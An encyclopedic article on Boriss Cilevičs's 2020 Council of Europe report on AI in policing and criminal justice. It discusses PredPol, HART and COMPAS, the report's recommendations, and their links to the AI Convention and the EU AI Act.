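Cilevičs presented an introductory memorandum to his committee in April 2019. He wrote that there had been a "widespread, growing backlash" against AI in policing and criminal justice by the time he finished his report. He included related developments in the United States from as late as July 2020.

On 4 November 2019, ten days before his committee questioned its experts, he spoke about AI in criminal justice at a conference on new technologies and human rights in St Petersburg. His talk had the same title as the report, in Russian. The Herzen State Pedagogical University, a local law institute and two other organisations hosted the conference.

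The committee held that hearing at its meeting in Berlin on 14 and 15 November. The experts were Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital rights and regulation at University College London, and Marion Oswald, a senior fellow in law at the University of Northumbria.

Veale discussed why police forces buy these systems. Cuts to social care create problems that the police end up handling on tight budgets, and suppliers present AI as a way to save money. Developers offer what is technically possible, and their products then start to determine how the police see the problem. Veale thought this amounted to handing policy-making to private companies. He wanted public bodies to employ their own experts, who could judge whether a product was useful and refuse it if it was not.

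The two experts also wanted a national register of the AI systems that public bodies use, and they thought the police should justify each system separately. They warned that a single system may do only limited harm, but several used one after another on the same data may do much more. They also said the police should not buy a system that they cannot examine and test themselves. Cilevičs adopted most of these suggestions with few changes. His draft resolution includes the register, the in-house experts and the testing, so the Berlin hearing probably shaped his recommendations more than any other part of the inquiry.

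He then planned to visit West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham. It was leading a project with eight other British forces and agencies and the consultancy Accenture to develop data tools for the police. One aim was to predict who might commit knife or gun crimes. The pandemic forced him to cancel the visit, so he held video calls with two of the force's officers, Chief Superintendent Chris Todd and Detective Chief Inspector Nick Dale, and with Tom McNeil, who sat on an ethics committee that advised on such projects.

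The ethics committee interested him because it was already doing some of what he wanted the law to require. The elected commissioner who oversees the force had set it up. Its advice did not bind the chief constable, but Cilevičs reported that the force had always followed it. A tool for managing offenders went through three versions before the committee approved it. McNeil told him that several other proposals, including a predictive model, had failed after feedback from community groups. Cilevičs also saw that the arrangement was weak because a future commissioner could abolish the committee.

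The officers told him that a person would always make the final decision and that the algorithm would only inform it. They also pointed out that Britain had no specific legislation on police use of AI. The national standard the College of Policing was drafting would not be mandatory. Cilevičs took the conversations as evidence that the police themselves saw a need for legal rules.

He consulted a narrow group of people. He thanked five for their contributions, and four of them had ties to the West Midlands, including Oswald, who also sat on the ethics committee. His favourable account of that committee therefore rests largely on what its members and the police told him. He listed no suppliers, defence lawyers or people whom a police algorithm had assessed among those he spoke to. In Spain, by contrast, he had met prosecutors and prisoners. For systems elsewhere he relied on published research,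 official documents and written criticisms by campaigners such as Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group. That was reasonable for the American systems, which researchers had already studied closely, but less satisfactory for Europe, where he had much less independent research to draw on.

### The vote

The committee, which Cilevičs now chaired, unanimously adopted his draft resolution and draft recommendation on 9 September 2020, according to the provisional version of his report, *Justice by algorithm*. The full Assembly would normally have debated them in Strasbourg that October.

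Six days later Daems announced that the October session would not take place because of the pandemic. The Standing Committee met instead. Leblanc (2020), in *PACE's October session replaced by Standing Committee meeting*, reported that the Assembly had already cancelled its April session and replaced its June session in the same way. The committee has about 60 members, including the Assembly's president and vice-presidents and the chairs of the political groups, national delegations and committees.

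The Standing Committee met by video on 12 and 13 October and again on 22 and 23 October. PACE called the meeting "enlarged" because every member of the Assembly could speak, though only Standing Committee members could vote. Cilevičs could vote because he chaired the Legal Affairs Committee.

The Standing Committee adopted his texts on 22 October 2020. *Council of Europe*, on the website AI-Regulation.com, lists them as Resolution 2342 and Recommendation 2182. They count as texts of the Assembly just as if it had voted on them in Strasbourg, although most of its members had no vote.

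## What did he argue about AI, and what followed?

Cilevičs argued that AI could significantly benefit police forces and courts if properly regulated, but that without regulation it could do particularly serious harm to human rights. He thought criminal justice needed rules more than most fields because its decisions can deprive people of their liberty, and because the police records used to train these systems often reflect past discrimination. He repeated the warning in his motion about officials who defer to a computer, and feared that people would be unable to contest a result nobody could explain.

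He based his proposals on five principles, which he took from research showing that existing guidelines on AI ethics largely agree. Transparency means that people should be able to understand how a system reaches its results. Justice and fairness rule out discrimination and entitle a person to challenge the outcome. The third principle is that a human must answer for any decision that affects someone's rights. The last two are safety and security, and privacy and data protection.

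He mostly used "AI" to mean machine learning, in which software derives its rules from large sets of past data. In 2020 he wrote that all current AI was "narrow", meaning that each system did one defined task. A single model can now write, program and interpret images, which makes it harder for authorities to specify the purpose of each system before they use it, as he requested.

### PredPol and the feedback loop

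PredPol was a Californian company that grew out of a project between the University of California and the Los Angeles police. Its software predicted where and when crimes would occur, so that officers could patrol those places. It learned from two to five years of a police force's records and used only the type, place and time of each crime. The company said that this ruled out civil rights violations, because the software never used information about ethnicity or income.

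Cilevičs disagreed because a place can reveal much of the information the company left out. Police find more crime in the neighbourhoods they watch most closely. Software trained on their records will predict more crime in those neighbourhoods and send police back there.

For example, suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 crimes a year. Out of habit, the police send six patrols to the first and four to the second, and each patrol records ten crimes. The records show 60 crimes in the first neighbourhood and 40 in the second. If the software divides patrols in proportion to the records, it will send six and four again, and a split that began as habit will seem to be based on evidence. If it instead moves one patrol each year to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime, the records will show 70 crimes against 30 the next year and 80 against 20 the year after. The first neighbourhood will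 then appear to have four times as much crime as the second, although both still have 100 crimes a year.

The bias persists in both versions but grows only in the second, and a lot depends on how the police act on the predictions. The loop is also weaker for crimes that victims usually report themselves, such as burglary. Cilevičs explained the mechanism well but gave no measurements of it from a city that used PredPol. He worried that the software would continue any ethnic profiling behind the original patrols and make it look objective, which critics call "tech-washing".

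He had better evidence on whether PredPol was worth buying. Kent Police, in south-east England, paid £100,000 a year to use it from December 2012 to March 2018, or more than £500,000 in all. Street crime reportedly fell by 6% during a four-month trial. But the force eventually said that although PredPol was good at predicting where crime would happen, it was harder to show that this had reduced crime. The force still planned a system of its own. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023.

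### HART and the suspects it rated

HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, helped police in Durham, in north-east England, decide whether to prosecute a suspect. The force developed it with researchers from Cambridge University, using data on 104,000 people arrested over five years. HART relied mainly on a suspect's offending history, but also used age, gender and area, and rated the risk of serious new offences within two years as low, medium or high. Suspects in the medium group could qualify for Checkpoint, a four-month alternative to prosecution that offered help with the causes of their offending.

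A tool like this can rate a harmless person as high-risk or fail to spot a dangerous one. Durham chose a version that made more of the first mistake to make fewer of the second. That choice is defensible on public safety grounds, but it harms people wrongly rated high-risk. The chief constable, Michael Barton, said people should be concerned if courts used HART, but that his force used it to reduce reoffending. Cilevičs replied that a suspect whom HART wrongly rated high-risk would lose the chance to join Checkpoint and could end up in pre-trial detention.

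The lead police officer on the project and several co-authors had warned that using postcodes could create a feedback loop. In 2017 Durham tried to rely less on them by adding Mosaic, a marketing dataset from the credit-checking company Experian. Mosaic profiled all 50 million adults in Britain and sorted them under labels such as "disconnected youth" and "Asian heritage". Using an ethnic label seems no better than using a postcode. The force dropped Mosaic in 2018, reportedly for financial reasons, and has since stopped using HART.

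Durham stressed that HART only advised and that trained officers decided. Cilevičs doubted that this would protect suspects in practice, because the budget cuts that had pushed the force towards new technology could also leave officers too little time to question its results. He also quoted an argument from Big Brother Watch, the civil liberties group, that HART was supposed to catch cases the police would miss. An officer who disagrees with the tool therefore can't easily tell whether it is wrong or has caught something the officer missed.

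Cilevičs contradicted himself about HART. He introduced it, along with PredPol and COMPAS, as a proprietary "black box", but later described how police and academics had built it. Durham said it was willing to show the algorithm and the data to a regulator, which Cilevičs called a strong argument for creating one. HART may still have been difficult to understand, but that is a different problem from commercial secrecy, because a police force can secure access to code through a contract but can't make a complicated model easy to explain that way.

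### COMPAS and the argument over fairness

COMPAS, made by the American company Equivant, mainly estimates whether a person will reoffend. When Cilevičs wrote, Florida used it in bail decisions, New York judges used it in sentencing, and Wisconsin used it from sentencing to parole.

ProPublica, an investigative news site, found that COMPAS was "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" across all crimes and very unreliable for violent ones. The tool was wrong about equally often for Black and white people, but it was far more likely to wrongly rate Black people high-risk and more likely to wrongly rate white people low-risk.

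Critics challenged both ProPublica's statistics and its reporting of them. One rebuttal attributed the apparent bias to the justice system, not to COMPAS. Cilevičs acknowledged the criticism but thought the harm to individuals was much the same however one described the problem.

He did not go into the statistics, which matter here because both sides can be right. The table uses invented numbers for two groups of 100 people each.

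| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, reoffended | 42 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| Rated low-risk | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, reoffended | 8 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high-risk | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
| Share of reoffenders wrongly rated low-risk | 8 of 50 (16%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

A defender of this tool can point out that a high-risk rating is right 70% of the time in both groups, and a critic that people in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to get one. This disparity arises because 50 people in group A reoffended, compared with 30 in group B. While that difference lasts, no imperfect tool can make its ratings equally reliable for both groups and also equalise both kinds of mistake. The difference may partly reflect policing, since courts and researchers usually learn about reoffending from arrests.

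Someone therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. Cilevičs quoted the view, from a commentary, that lawmakers, judges and the public should have a say, but he did not ask states to make the choice. A government could adopt his principle of justice and fairness and still not know whether a tool like COMPAS satisfied it.

### What he asked states to do

The Standing Committee made only minor wording changes to Cilevičs's draft. His resolution contains 13 requests. The broadest is for each state to pass a legal framework for AI in policing and criminal justice. Several others are specific enough that someone could check whether a government has complied.

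Under the text, states should keep a register of every AI system in the public sector and consult it before adding another, to catch the cumulative harm that the experts in Berlin had warned about. The text does not require the register to be public. Public bodies should have their own experts and should openly assess a system's effect on human rights before introducing it and at intervals afterwards, with particular attention to minorities. People should be able to challenge the use of a system in court.

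Two of the requests could have stopped purchases. The first was that authorities confirm a system works before using it, which Kent would have struggled to do even after five years with PredPol. The second was that they use only systems they can examine and test on site. The second request amounts to a ban on products whose suppliers refuse access, the closest he came to prohibiting anything.

### Is regulation too early, or too little?

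Cilevičs disagreed with those who thought it was premature to regulate AI while it was still developing, and he cited the history of the internet. In 1996 the activist John Perry Barlow declared cyberspace independent of governments, and for years governments largely left internet companies unregulated. Cilevičs quoted Professor Paul Nemitz, who blamed this failure to regulate for mass surveillance, incitement to hatred and the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Cilevičs saw even less reason to wait with AI, because large corporations already controlled it.

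The comparison shows that delay can be harmful, but it offers little help in choosing which rules to adopt. It also applies better to social networks than to police forces, which already have to obey human rights law. His legal argument is stronger. The European Convention requires a lawful basis for detention and a fair trial, and a state cannot meet those requirements with a system that neither the judge nor the defendant can question. His worry about "ethics shopping", in which AI work moves to places with lower standards, is more convincing for developers than for the police, because a force such as Kent Police cannot relocate.

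He had more trouble answering the opposite objection, that safeguards will not be enough. He quoted a July 2019 statement by American academics that the flaws in pre-trial risk tools "cannot be resolved with technical fixes". He also cited the Pretrial Justice Institute, an American non-profit that had promoted such tools as an alternative to cash bail, which keeps defendants in jail if they cannot pay. Detention rates fell, but about 50% of detainees were still Black and 30% white, and in July 2020 the institute withdrew its support.

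Cilevičs asked for safeguards but did not explain why he rejected the academics' conclusion. Fair Trials' *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems* (2022) similarly attributes the use of these systems to pressure to save money and a belief that technology is impartial. But Fair Trials, which campaigns for the rights of people accused of crimes, wants to prohibit systems that predict or profile criminality.

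He could have defended his position with the institute's own figures, which showed that fewer people went to jail while courts used the tools. A ban would also send judges back to cash bail or their own intuition, which can be biased too. But if biased arrest data cannot be repaired, every tool that depends on it should fail an honest impact assessment. His safeguards would then have much the same effect as a ban, but only in countries that applied them strictly.

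His evidence was also narrow. His main examples were British and American, and he named no European court that used anything like COMPAS. The one continental system he described in detail was Dutch software that searches old case files for evidence worth retesting with new forensic methods. This was his most favourable example, since the same work could take officers weeks per case. But he also found that the police were keeping data beyond the legal time limit to use it, and that the Dutch government had accepted this.

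### From the Assembly to the AI Convention

Cilevičs recommended that the Committee of Ministers consider the particular risks of AI in criminal justice when deciding whether Europe needed a legal framework. Eight weeks later, in December 2020, CAHAI adopted its study of that question. According to Inside Privacy's *The Council of Europe Publishes Feasibility Study on Developing a Legal Instrument*, the study concluded that existing rules were not enough and proposed a mix of binding and non-binding texts.

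Government experts on human rights then reviewed his recommendation in the Council of Europe's *CDDH comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2182(2020)* (2021). They stressed the importance of his report and fully shared his concern about ethics shopping. The Committee of Ministers replied in October 2021 that it "shares the view" of the Assembly on the benefits and risks of AI, and that it had given priority to a legal framework to avoid a patchwork of national rules. The ministers clearly agreed with him, but this does not show that he changed anyone's mind, because they had set up CAHAI to explore such a framework a year before he finished his report.

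The ministers adopted the AI Convention on 17 May 2024. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) lists his resolution and recommendation among the texts the negotiators took into account. His influence is therefore documented, though the negotiators also considered the Assembly's six other AI reports of 2020 and texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the EU.

The treaty requires less of states than he called for. They can comply through existing laws or even non-binding guidance, and they may take the special features of law enforcement into account. When the Assembly unanimously backed the draft in April 2024, it regretted the imbalance between public and private bodies, as Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* reported. States have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, but this matters less for police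 software because the treaty's main obligations cover public authorities and companies acting on their behalf.

The AI Convention is not yet in force. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so all three required member ratifications are still missing. No EU country, including Latvia, has signed separately.

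In 2024, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers also adopted non-binding guidance on a related subject, AI in prisons and probation services (*Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5*).

### The EU's partial ban on crime prediction

The EU's AI Act goes further than Cilevičs did in one respect, because it bans some crime prediction outright. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that it covers systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime only if they do so solely from profiling or personality traits. The European Commission's *Recital 42* bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, which means the state should judge people on what they have done, and not on a prediction from their nationality, address or debts. Cilevičs had similar concerns, but this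 is not evidence that he influenced the ban.

A tool like PredPol would generally remain legal. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines exclude predictions about places from the ban unless someone uses the location data to profile a person. The ban therefore does not address the feedback loop between patrols and records.

A tool like HART is harder to classify. The ban could apply if the tool only profiled suspects. The European Union (2024) treats police systems that use more than profiling to assess the risk of reoffending as "high-risk", so police may use them under stricter rules. Those rules do not apply yet. In 2026 the Council of the EU still described them as awaiting application, and Addicting Info's *The EU AI Act explained* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved some of the Act's deadlines to 2027.

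The delay affects systems that Cilevičs did not study. German police forces have been adopting software that analyses data from many sources. Pfeffer (2026) concludes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that such tools will usually count as high-risk. She adds that many of the limits Germany's constitution places on them are still unsettled.

The AI Act does not govern how police in Kent or Durham, or courts in Florida, use such tools at home. Britain and the United States have signed the AI Convention, but neither has ratified it.
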